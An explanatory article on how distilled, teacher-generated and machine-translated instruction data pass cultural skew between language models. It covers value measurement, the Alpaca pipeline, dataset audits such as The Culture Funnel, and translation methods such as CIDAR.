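# How synthetic, distilled and machine-translated training data pass cultural skew between language models

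## Teacher models, student models and what cultural skew means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Groups in many countries now build such models for their own languages, but they seldom write all the training text themselves. Much of it comes from a stronger model, usually an American one, or from machine-translated English text. Cultural skew is a systematic lean of a dataset or model towards the content or values of some populations over others. Borrowed text may carry its source's skew into the new model, so an assistant built for Nigeria or Vietnam could answer in the local language but give advice better suited to people in Stockholm.

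### How a model becomes an assistant

Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and its parameters are adjusted to predict each next piece of text from what came before. The pretrained model can reproduce a great deal of information but is bad at responding to requests. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because web pages often do. In supervised fine-tuning, developers correct this by training the model further on instruction data, which are pairs of a request and a good answer, until it produces answers of that kind. Preference optimisation usually follows. A person or another model compares several answers to the same request and marks the best one, and further training makes the model favour answers like that one over answers like those rejected. The base model of any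 round of further training is the model that round starts from. It may have had only pretraining, or it may already be a working assistant.

The later stages need far less text than pretraining, but someone has to pay skilled writers to produce it. Large American firms can afford this for English. A group working on a smaller language often has neither the budget nor native data, which is text originally written in the language by its speakers. It can instead machine-translate English instruction data, or send requests to a commercial model and train on the answers, a method that Stanford's Alpaca project popularized in 2023. In this second method, called distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers.

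A student can also learn from the probabilities that a teacher gives to each possible next word, which hold more information than the single word the teacher writes. Distillation can happen during pretraining, too. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) note in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that Google's two smaller Gemma models learned from a more capable teacher, while the largest one had standard pretraining. Cultural skew that a student like that picked up in pretraining may therefore also have come from its teacher.

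### Content, stance and style

Training data can carry cultural content, meaning the people, places, customs, institutions and facts that a text mentions or assumes. They can also carry a stance, which is a position on a question of value, and they carry style, such as length, tone and layout.

An answer's cultural content, stance and format can easily vary independently. Suppose a woman in Lagos writes that her parents object to the man she wants to marry. An answer with Nigerian content and an individualist stance might mention the introduction ceremony between the families, the bride price and the guests' matching cloth, then tell her that the decision is hers alone. An answer with American content and a deferential stance might mention bridesmaids and a rehearsal dinner, then tell her not to marry without her parents' blessing. Both might open with a line of sympathy, give five bullet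 points and close with an offer of more help. A student model that has picked up its teacher's bullet points may therefore not have picked up anything about marriage, and replacing the bridesmaids with matching cloth would not change the advice.

### Measuring a lean

Rystrøm and colleagues treat a culture as a distribution of stances rather than a single stance, because people within a country disagree. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, but the subject is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. Such distributions usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), whose interviewers have questioned national samples in successive waves since 1981.

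The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel turned part of the survey into a map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security, conformity, distrust of others) to self-expression values (tolerance, autonomy, taking part in public life). Its vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, authority, national pride) to secular-rational values, which place less weight on these. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators used to build the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, an index of "post-materialist" goals and an index of personal autonomy. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions along which many answers vary together, gives each respondent two scores.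 A country's position on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same questions and apply the same calculations to its answers. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told the model to respond as "an average human being", tried ten variants of that phrase and averaged the results. The distance between two points represents the difference in their values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cautions that the map is better read as a picture of similarity than as a ranking.

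Other researchers skip the map and compare whole distributions of answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 of them from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and 353 from the WVS. For each question they take the probability that the model gives to each option and set it beside the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. The similarity between model and country is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. *CultureBank* (2024) spells out the distance between a model's distribution $P$ and a country's distribution $Q$:

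$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $M$ is the midpoint between the two distributions, and $D(P\,\|\,M)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of $p_i\log_2(p_i/m_i)$ over the options. It is zero when $P$ and $M$ agree and grows as they become more different. The distance is the same whichever distribution comes first and stays between 0 and 1, properties that *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives as reasons for using it.

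One of the survey questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If these are the only two options, the midpoint between the model and the American public is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The model diverges from that midpoint by 0.267 and the American public by 0.145. The average of these divergences is 0.206, its square root is 0.454, and the similarity is 1 − 0.454, or about 0.55. The same steps for Russia give a distance of 0.776 and a similarity of 0.22. On this question the model is closer to the American public than to the Russian public, but it is still not close to the American public, because about two in five Americans chose an option to which the model gave almost no probability.

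The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as a shift to "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much probability would have to move along the scale and how far.

Cultural content needs a different kind of test, one with right and wrong answers. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions on cultural knowledge, and at least four of five annotators must agree on each. BLEnD has questions on everyday life that native speakers curated for 16 countries and 13 languages. The figures for both come from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). NormAd uses short stories to test whether a model can judge if a character's behaviour is acceptable by the norms of a given country. A model could do well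 on all three tests and still give everyone the same individualist advice.

### How far to trust the numbers

Most of these value scores treat each country as uniform. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a country hides how much its people disagree. Models add to the problem because their answers vary too little. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that model answers were bunched much more tightly than those of the people they were meant to imitate. The surveys are also not fully comparable across countries. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov, which found that the index of "emancipative values", a close relative of the self-expression axis, does not measure quite the same thing in different cultural zones.

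Forced choices cause more problems. Didenko and colleagues also describe a test in which Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires that mix statements with their opposites. People who agree more with the statements agree less with their opposites (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with the opposites (+0.61 to +0.81). Much of what looks like a model's value profile can therefore be a tendency to agree with any statement.

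Some models also refuse survey questions or give noncommittal answers. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) put direct survey questions to three small open models. The Llama model refused up to 30% of them, and 40% of the Qwen model's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. When the researchers rewrote the questions as two-option dilemmas from family, work and law and measured the probability of each option, all three models moved further towards secular and self-expression values. If that holds for larger models, direct questionnaires understate how far models lean towards those values.

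A model's answers also depend on how the instructions are worded. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the ten map questions under 30 versions of the instructions. For 42% of the usable model-question pairs, answers varied more with wording and random sampling than they did between models. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

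This seems to rule out saying exactly where a model sits, but it is less of a problem for comparisons between models. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options. The models picked the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80% of the time when judging someone else's conduct. (That option nearly always came second, so part of both figures may reflect a bias toward the second option.) Yet the ranking of the models agreed across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings far better than chance, though models in the middle could still shift by 9 to 14 places. A study of propagation compares a student with its own base model under identical prompts. That difference can be informative even when a single coordinate is not, but it has to exceed the noise, and many published coordinates come without a noise estimate.

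### Where the teachers sit

The best-known study of teacher models' cultural values covers models that are now old. In it, Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-3.5-turbo, which generated many early instruction datasets, was closest to Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied on the axis from traditional to secular values. GPT-3 was near the world average, while GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular. OpenAI had introduced training on human feedback between these two models, and Tao and colleagues suspect that the raters' own culture caused part of the shift, though OpenAI has disclosed too little for anyone to check this.

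Newer models still lean toward self-expression values. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their twelve models on the map, and all ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half. In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 leading models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one fell in the same half, and two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were beyond Sweden.

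*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares models' default answers with their answers when a country is named. The study asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus how people would answer the map's questions, and covered 40 countries. Its map has a smaller scale than the one Tao and colleagues used, with the average country 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country and referred only to "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. Giving the world average every time would have produced an error of about 0.40, so the models' default answers are off-centre. When the prompt named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models can therefore estimate fairly well what Iranians or Nigerians say in surveys, but their answers don't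 reflect this unless the prompt names the country. Even then, three of the four models placed countries somewhat too far towards self-expression.

These findings concern survey answers, but instruction data consist mostly of explanations and advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given ten personal dilemmas, including ones about arranged marriage and duty to parents, for users from ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 answers on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85) and reversed for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype, but Japan also has the most individualist survey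 score of the ten, so advice that hardly varied by country would also fall below it. The gap sizes are approximate because they equate a model's rating with a survey scale. The average lean towards individualism is harder to dismiss, and all three models showed it.

Asking the teacher to write in the student's language does not fix cultural skew. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found that answers to 260 World Values Survey items in English and Chinese clustered more by language than by model. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that switching the language changed models' answers noticeably but brought them hardly any closer to those of the language's speakers. They tested seven languages and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the gap grew slightly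 for three of the models.

Teacher models still differ in their politics. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports on a study in which models leaned towards the ideology of the companies and countries that built them. Models that lean the same way on the cultural map can disagree on particular political questions, and those differences can help a researcher work out which teacher influenced a student.

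### What a claim of propagation has to establish

Suppose a teacher leans towards self-expression values, and a student that learned from its answers leans the same way. That is a resemblance. To show that the lean travelled through the data, three links have to hold:

- The teacher has the skew, on the questions and in the language for which it wrote the data.
- The data carry it. A set of requests about spreadsheets and Python code may contain no stance at all, whatever its author would say about divorce.
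- The student moves towards the skew further than its base model and its other training explain.

Evidence for the last link is the hardest to get, because pretraining could also explain any resemblance. Durmus and colleagues think that their model's American lean probably comes from mostly English pretraining data and feedback from North American raters. They also compared versions with more and less human-feedback training, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. *The Economist*'s test also suggests that pretraining matters, because its one exception, Talkie, was trained only on text from before 1931 and came out more conservative and less secular than the other models.

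Other evidence points to the later stages of training. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Rozado in which assistant models leaned left on political tests, while base models, which had only been pretrained, were comparatively neutral. This evidence is limited because a base model that picks options almost at random will also score as neutral. Rystrøm and colleagues propose a sharper test. If pretraining sets a model's values, a Danish prompt should bring out Danish values, but if English fine-tuning sets them, the same prompt should bring out American values. In their data, skill in a language and fit with its speakers' values rose together in the Gemma family but not in OpenAI's models, so neither account explains both groups of models.

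Researchers can find out where cultural skew comes from more reliably through an experiment than by comparing finished models. They train several copies of one base model on the same requests, giving one copy the teacher's answers, another the answers of local people, and perhaps a third the answers of a different teacher. If each copy moves towards the cultural profile of whoever wrote its answers, the skew came from the answers. If all the copies move the same way, the cause is something they share, such as the requests or assistant training itself. If none of them moves, any skew they have was already in the base model.

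## What teacher-written instruction sets contain

A teacher model can write only the answers in a set of instruction data, or it can write the requests as well, as in Stanford's Alpaca project. People who write their own requests can ask about their own weddings, exams and landlords, even if the teacher's answers don't address what they meant. When the teacher also writes the requests, its defaults affect which subjects come up.

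### From 175 seeds to 52,000 tasks

Alpaca's method came from *Self-Instruct*, by Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022). They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. A program then drew eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list. GPT-3 also wrote the inputs and answers. The program filtered the new tasks, added those that passed to the pool and repeated the process until it had 52,445 instructions. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result, so the teacher and the student were the same model.

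*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the seeds but used a stronger teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and a different student model, Meta's LLaMA 7B. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers by the project's five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

In the generation code released by tatsu-lab, the Stanford team's GitHub account, each prompt contains three randomly chosen seeds, and the teacher continues the numbered list to item 19, adding 16 new tasks. The finished dataset has 52,002 tasks, which takes at least 3,251 prompts, so the average seed went to the teacher more than 55 times. The small group of computer scientists who wrote the seeds, most of them at American institutions, therefore had a large influence on what counts as a typical task. In their datasheet,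 *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to pinpoint who or what the tasks represent.

The teacher adds its own defaults when it generates new tasks. The prompt, which *alpaca inst gen* reproduces, calls for 20 diverse instructions and describes diversity as variety in verbs, phrasing and types of task. A teacher could meet all of those requirements with tasks that assume an American setting. Wang and colleagues expected a problem of this sort with their own method. They thought the method would probably help most with tasks that are common in pretraining text, and they worried that repeated rounds might amplify social biases. Alpaca partly avoids this amplification because its program never puts the teacher's generated tasks back into the prompt.

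The filter can also change the cultural mix. It compares each new instruction with all the existing ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. If two instructions have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed) has $L$ words, the score is

$$F=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

and Alpaca's program drops the newcomer if $F$ is above 0.7. Suppose that the pool already contains "Describe how Americans celebrate Thanksgiving with their families" and the teacher now writes "Describe how Ghanaians celebrate Homowo with their families". Each has eight words and they share six, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75, and the Ghanaian request goes. Had it come first, the American one would have gone instead, but a teacher with an American default is likelier to write the American version first. On the other hand, the same rule cuts a hundred near-identical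 Thanksgiving requests down to one, which limits the lean.

Some of the program's other rules are cruder. It drops any instruction whose first character is outside the basic Latin set, which excludes Hindi, Arabic and Chinese but not Swahili. It also drops instructions that contain words such as "map", "video" or "music", because a text model can't draw or play anything. This rule would remove a question about the history of Ghanaian highlife music, as well as one about country music. The published data don't show how much these rules removed, since the program saves only the instructions it keeps.

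### What models write when nobody names a place

Researchers have counted names and places mainly in translated versions of Alpaca, but other English datasets give an idea of what a teacher adds. *WANLI* (2022) describes a set of sentence pairs that GPT-3 drafted and crowd workers revised. The United States accounts for 46% of the place mentions in that set, against 26% in MultiNLI, an older crowd-sourced set. The combined share of Europe and North America rises less, from 71% to 79%. Excluding the United States, that share falls from 45% to 33%, while the rest of the world's falls from 29% to 21%. The shift was therefore towards the United States specifically, and away from Europe as well as the rest of the world.

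The same pattern appears in work more recent than GPT-3, on requests that teach models to operate software tools such as a weather service. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) lists 20 location values from plain generation, and 11 of them are San Francisco, New York or the latitude of one of those cities. A method designed for variety produced New York once and never produced San Francisco. Twenty examples are too few for a reliable rate, but the comparison suggests that developers can fix this particular problem fairly easily.

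Specifying a person's nationality doesn't always keep Western details out of the rest of their biography. *SynthBio* (2021), a set of fictional biographies that a model drafted and people edited, was designed to cover nationalities as evenly as possible. The paper's audit of a small sample still found too many Western institutions and awards.

The American default also depends on the subject. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers differ by country, without naming the country. The models tended to fall back on the United States, but explicit American framing was rare (1.4% on average), so readers would seldom be warned. On leisure and culture, including sports and retirement, the models mostly avoided this default but showed their strongest preference for some countries over others that share the same language. Across all subjects, they tended to favour countries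 with more speakers of a language, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of speakers. A Spanish-language dataset could therefore be skewed in ways that have little to do with the United States.

Some defaults in model-written stories aren't tied to any real country. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story with no further instructions. Just over half featured a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words (three names, seven occupations and "lighthouse"). "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary English novels. The study used only English prompts and didn't measure cultural values. These story elements aren't especially American, but a student model that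 learns storytelling from such a teacher will be trained on very few stories set in Lagos or Hanoi.

### Rewritten requests and logged chats

Evol-Instruct, a later method used for the WizardLM models, has a teacher model rewrite existing requests to make them harder, for example by adding constraints, and then answer them. The rewriting may add cultural content. "Plan a wedding" doesn't specify a country, but a harder version needs a guest list, a venue and a budget, and the teacher has to pick a currency for the budget.

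ShareGPT instead collects conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. According to *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), more than 70% of them are in English, about 6% are in Simplified Chinese, and the rest are in 43 other languages. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. It contains a million conversations in 68 languages, but *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) warns that the users were mostly people comfortable with that kind of interface. In both datasets, OpenAI's models answer questions on subjects the users chose. A Korean user's question about a parent's sixtieth birthday would bring Korean content into the data, but the answer would still reflect the teacher model's stance.

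In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift". They counted both forms in 21 instruction and preference datasets, including all of these sources except WildChat. American forms outnumbered British ones in all 21.

| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the answers | American forms |
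|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct v2 | Teacher, from earlier requests | Teacher | 89.7% |
| Alpaca (cleaned) | Teacher, from human seeds | Teacher | 85.4% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | Teacher | 84.4% |
| OpenAssistant v2 | Volunteers | Volunteers | 83.1% |
| No Robots | Paid writers | Paid writers | 76.5% |
| Dolly 15k | Company staff | Company staff | 65.3% |

The teacher-written sets have the highest shares of American usage, but the volunteers who wrote OpenAssistant come close. In OpenOrca, OpenAI's models answer requests from FLAN, an older collection of academic tasks. OpenOrca's American share is 71.8%, close to FLAN's 69.8%, so the source of the requests seems to matter as well as the teacher.

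Alpaca also uses American spelling more than the web does. Nayeem and Rafiei found an average American share across spelling pairs of 75% in C4, a large web collection used for pretraining, and 95% in Alpaca. Human writers can also be well above the web, since the share was 78% in the human-written Dolly but 90% in No Robots, which is also human-written. Spelling is only a matter of style, but these figures show that a regional default can be stronger in instruction data than in pretraining text.

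### Large mixtures

Developers now combine many such sources. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model, which let Hamilton and Mimno search the data from the later training stages for stories. They found 78,958, about three quarters of them from WildChat or datasets derived from it. Many were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Logged chats evidently bring in their users' interests, though those interests may have little to do with local customs.

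Fewer than 4% of these stories contained any of the 11 lighthouse words, yet OLMo 3 was one of the four models that kept writing about lighthouses. The name Elara hardly ever occurs in published novels but appears 108 times per million words in the stories from OLMo 3's later training, as one would expect if earlier models had written many of them. In the 20,000 new stories, the rate was 1,221 per million. The share of stories with lighthouse words was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, a further stage in which the model practises and is scored. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that this later training favours inoffensive stories, but they have not tested this. Counting what a dataset contains is a poor way to predict what a model trained on it will write by default.

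### The Culture Funnel audit

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of cultural content in training data. The team, at the AI company Cohere's research arm, used the language model Command A to label 5.6 million items by subject, type of task, location and kind of cultural content. The cultural labels covered knowledge of customs, values, social behaviour, stereotypes and a general category for things like currencies. The model labelled the remaining items as having no cultural content or as uncertain.

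| Dataset | Use or origin | Items labelled | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining text from the web | 860,000 | 64.99% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 1.51 million | 12.06% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data with AI ratings | 61,900 | 17.89% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.76% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction data from a multilingual community | 134,000 | 67.99% |
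| ShareLM | Logged user chats | 2.91 million | 23.92% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a funnel in which cultural content shrinks at each stage of training. The shares don't quite follow that order, since UltraFeedback's is higher than Dolci's. But every later stage has a much smaller share than pretraining, and Dolci's is only half that of real user chats. If anything, the Dolci figure is too high, because the team left out its sections on code and tool use before labelling.

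Much of the drop in cultural share comes from a different mix of subjects. Mathematics, which seldom refers to customs, makes up 42% of the labelled Dolci items and less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample. But the share also falls within subjects, from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts and from 87% to 39% in the social sciences. By a rough calculation from the published figures, Dolci's total would be about 35% instead of 12% if each subject had the same cultural share as in CulturaX. If CulturaX kept its mix of subjects but had Dolci's share within each, its total would be about 26% instead of 65%. The different mix of subjects therefore explains between a quarter and slightly more than half of the drop, depending on which of the two changes is applied first.

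The rest of the fall may be partly an artefact of text length. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents in CulturaX but only the requests in the later datasets, and a web page of several thousand words is more likely to mention a festival than a two-line question. Another error makes the fall look smaller. Under the labelling instructions, a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean counts as cultural whatever the passage is about, and 95% of all translation tasks in the pooled training sets and user chats were labelled cultural.

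The labels are noisy. In each of seven language varieties, three native speakers labelled 100 Aya requests. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On culture, the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.61 in Hindi, but only 0.27 in English and 0.11 in Traditional Chinese. Agreement among the human annotators was also low, at 0.24 to 0.57. Some of this disagreement must be about which kind of culture an item has, which doesn't affect the totals. This much noise is unlikely to explain a gap like the one between 65% and 0.76%, but it makes the difference between Dolci and UltraFeedback hard to interpret. Agreement on locations was much better, at 0.85 or above in every variety except Korean.

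By those location labels, India, rather than the United States, is the most frequent location in the cultural content of both CulturaX and Dolci. For CulturaX this could easily result from the sampling, because the team took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, and India has many languages. Among the English documents alone, the United States leads with 18% of the cultural items that have a location, and India follows with 8%. The team sampled Dolci evenly, so India's lead there needs some other explanation.

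Scarcity of cultural content and a lean towards America are separate properties of a dataset, and either can occur without the other. OpenThoughts has almost no cultural content in its requests, so any skew it passes on would have to come from elsewhere. A dataset of a million questions about American holidays would have plenty of cultural content and a severe skew. Sahu and colleagues have good evidence of scarcity in the requests used for later training, but they have much less evidence about whose culture the remaining content favours.

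Their audit also leaves out the teacher's answers. They reasonably assume that a request with cultural content will get an answer with cultural content, but so can a request without it. "Write a story" has no cultural content. A request for advice about a quarrel with one's parents has none on its face either, though the answer will probably take a cultural stance.

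## What machine translation carries into another language

English instruction data leans towards American settings, but developers of assistants in other languages often start from this data because they have little else. *CIDAR* (Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first release of the volunteer-written OpenAssistant dataset had only 666 Arabic items, while one dataset based on machine translation had about 67,000. *A Method for Improving Multilingual Quality and Diversity of Instruction Fine-Tuning Datasets* (September 2025) still described machine translation from English as the main source of instruction data in other languages.

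### Four ways to make the data

An English dataset might contain a request for a toast at a family's Thanksgiving dinner. The teacher model writes a toast that praises the turkey and cranberry sauce, invites everyone to share what they are grateful for, and tells the teenagers to follow their own dreams, whatever the family thinks. The occasion and the food are American, and the advice is individualist. Developers who want Arabic instruction data have four main options, each of which would treat this invented example differently.

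Developers can translate both the request and the answer. FreedomIntelligence's *Multilingual Supervised Instruction Fine-tuning* project used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4. *Okapi* (2023) used ChatGPT to translate Alpaca's instructions, and 106,000 more made by the same method, into 26 languages. When developers translate both halves, all the cultural content of the English pair carries over, including the stance the teacher model took in English, except where the translator makes mistakes.

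Another option is to translate only the requests and have a teacher model answer them in the target language. *Bactrian-X* (Li, Koto and colleagues, 2023) started with 67,000 English requests, 52,000 from Alpaca and the rest from the human-written Dolly. Li and colleagues used Google Translate to put the requests into 51 other languages and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer each one in its own language. With the English originals, this made 3.4 million pairs. Translating the requests cost about $10,000. Generating the answers cost about $3,000, while translating them would have cost roughly $30,000 because they are about three times as long as the requests. Li and colleagues also wanted to avoid answers that read like translations. AceGPT, an Arabic model, was trained partly on data made in the same way, with GPT-4 as the teacher.

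Under this method, the request keeps its American content, and the answer has to follow it. The answer's stance is the teacher's stance in the new language. That may differ from its stance in English, but evidence on current models suggests that switching languages brings their answers hardly any closer to those of the language's speakers. Translation errors also become harder to notice. If the translator renders "toast" as the word for toasted bread, the teacher will write fluent instructions for toasting bread, and the finished pair will look fine.

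Bactrian-X has 3.4 million request-answer pairs but only 67,000 different requests, so models trained on it in Burmese, Tamil and Tagalog all learn from questions written by Alpaca's teacher model or an American company's staff. Li and colleagues checked the translations by translating 100 requests per language back into English and comparing them with the originals. This tests accuracy, not cultural fit, so a request about Thanksgiving would get full marks if it came back unchanged. Native speakers of six languages also rated the answers for fluency and informativeness, but not for whether they suited local readers.

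A third option avoids translation by collecting requests that people wrote in their own languages. *Tagengo* (Devine, 2024) started with a million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. After filtering, GPT-4 wrote new answers to the opening requests, producing 76,338 request-answer pairs in 74 languages. As in ShareGPT and WildChat, users chose the subjects, but the stance in each answer comes from the teacher model. AceGPT's developers did something similar with Arabic questions from Quora.

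Devine's filters may have removed some local content. The people who collected the conversations had replaced personal names with placeholders such as "NAME_1", and Devine deleted every request that contained the letters "name". This removed about 183,000 of the remaining 936,000 requests, probably including many letters, stories and questions about public figures. It would also remove an English request for a Vietnamese recipe, because "Vietnamese" contains "name". A later filter for near-duplicates removed about 75% of the remaining Chinese requests but only about 40% of the Portuguese ones. Devine suggests that either the similarity measure or users' habits could explain the difference.

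Finally, developers can translate a dataset and then localise it by hand, which means rewriting it so that its content, and not only its words, fits the readers' culture. Alyafeai and colleagues made the Arabic dataset CIDAR this way. Reviewers decide which cultural content to replace, but the English answer's stance remains unless a reviewer notices it and objects.

The invented toast might end up as follows:

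| Method | Occasion | Food and customs | Advice to the teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate request and answer | Thanksgiving | Same as in English | Same as in English |
| Translate request, generate new answer | Thanksgiving | Teacher's choice when writing Arabic | Teacher's view when writing Arabic |
| Collect native request, generate answer | User's choice, perhaps an engagement party | Partly the user's, partly the teacher's | Teacher's view when writing Arabic |
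| Translate, then localise | Reviewer's choice, perhaps a graduation dinner | Reviewer's choice | Probably the same as in English |

For many requests, such as an explanation of photosynthesis, the choice of method makes little cultural difference because the answer needs few local details. *UltraLink* (2024) divides its data for each language into language-specific chat, other chat, mathematics and code. A developer who can tell these apart could pay native writers for the language-specific chat and translate the rest. Requests for advice are harder to sort because they can look culturally neutral when they aren't.

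### What translators keep and what they flatten

Language models may stay close to the source's meaning unless they are asked to localise. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle cultural references in sentences from novels such as *The Great Gatsby* and *Don Quixote*, across 12 pairs of source and target language. The paper distinguishes semantic translation, which stays close to the meaning of the source, from communicative translation, which aims to sound natural to the new readers and have the same effect on them. Each model translated the sentences three times: once with no stated strategy, once with instructions to translate semantically, and once with instructions to translate communicatively. The translations made without a stated strategy were more like the semantic ones.

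This default is sensible for a novel, since someone reading *The Great Gatsby* in Chinese still wants it to be set on Long Island. It is less suitable for instruction data, which should resemble what local users would ask. Even a communicative translation would normally make Thanksgiving easier for an Arab reader to understand rather than replace it with another occasion, so developers who want different content have to ask for it.

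Machine translation preserves tone less faithfully. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) used messages between Wikipedia editors that native speakers had rated for politeness. They trained a separate model for each language to score politeness from 0 to 1, then compared messages originally written in that language with messages translated into it from English. Scores for the translations clustered around the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 in Spanish, compared with 0.23 for native messages. The corresponding figures were 0.09 and 0.20 in Japanese, and 0.13 and 0.20 in Chinese. Very rude and very courteous messages were rare among the translations but fairly common among the native messages.

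A student model trained on such translations would see fewer examples of how Japanese speakers address a professor or complain to a stranger. Two standard automatic metrics of translation quality also failed to detect how well a translation preserved tone. The size of the effect is uncertain because the scoring models were trained on native text. If their predictions were less certain for translated text, they may have given it scores too close to the middle.

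### What the CIDAR reviewers changed

CIDAR shows most clearly how much a translated dataset needs changing. Alyafeai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 9,109 items into Arabic from AlpaGasus, a selection of higher-quality items from Alpaca. They added 891 questions and answers about Arabic language and grammar from a website, for a total of 10,000. Twelve native speakers then reviewed the items as volunteers, with instructions to correct the language and replace Western content with content from the Arab region.

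The reviewers changed 5,871 of the 9,109 translated items, or 64.5%. They edited 4,879 answers and 3,202 requests, so in 2,669 items they changed only the answer. Alyafeai and colleagues note that a small change to a request can force a complete rewrite of the answer. For example, if a reviewer replaces a US state in a request for tourist attractions, every attraction in the answer must change too.

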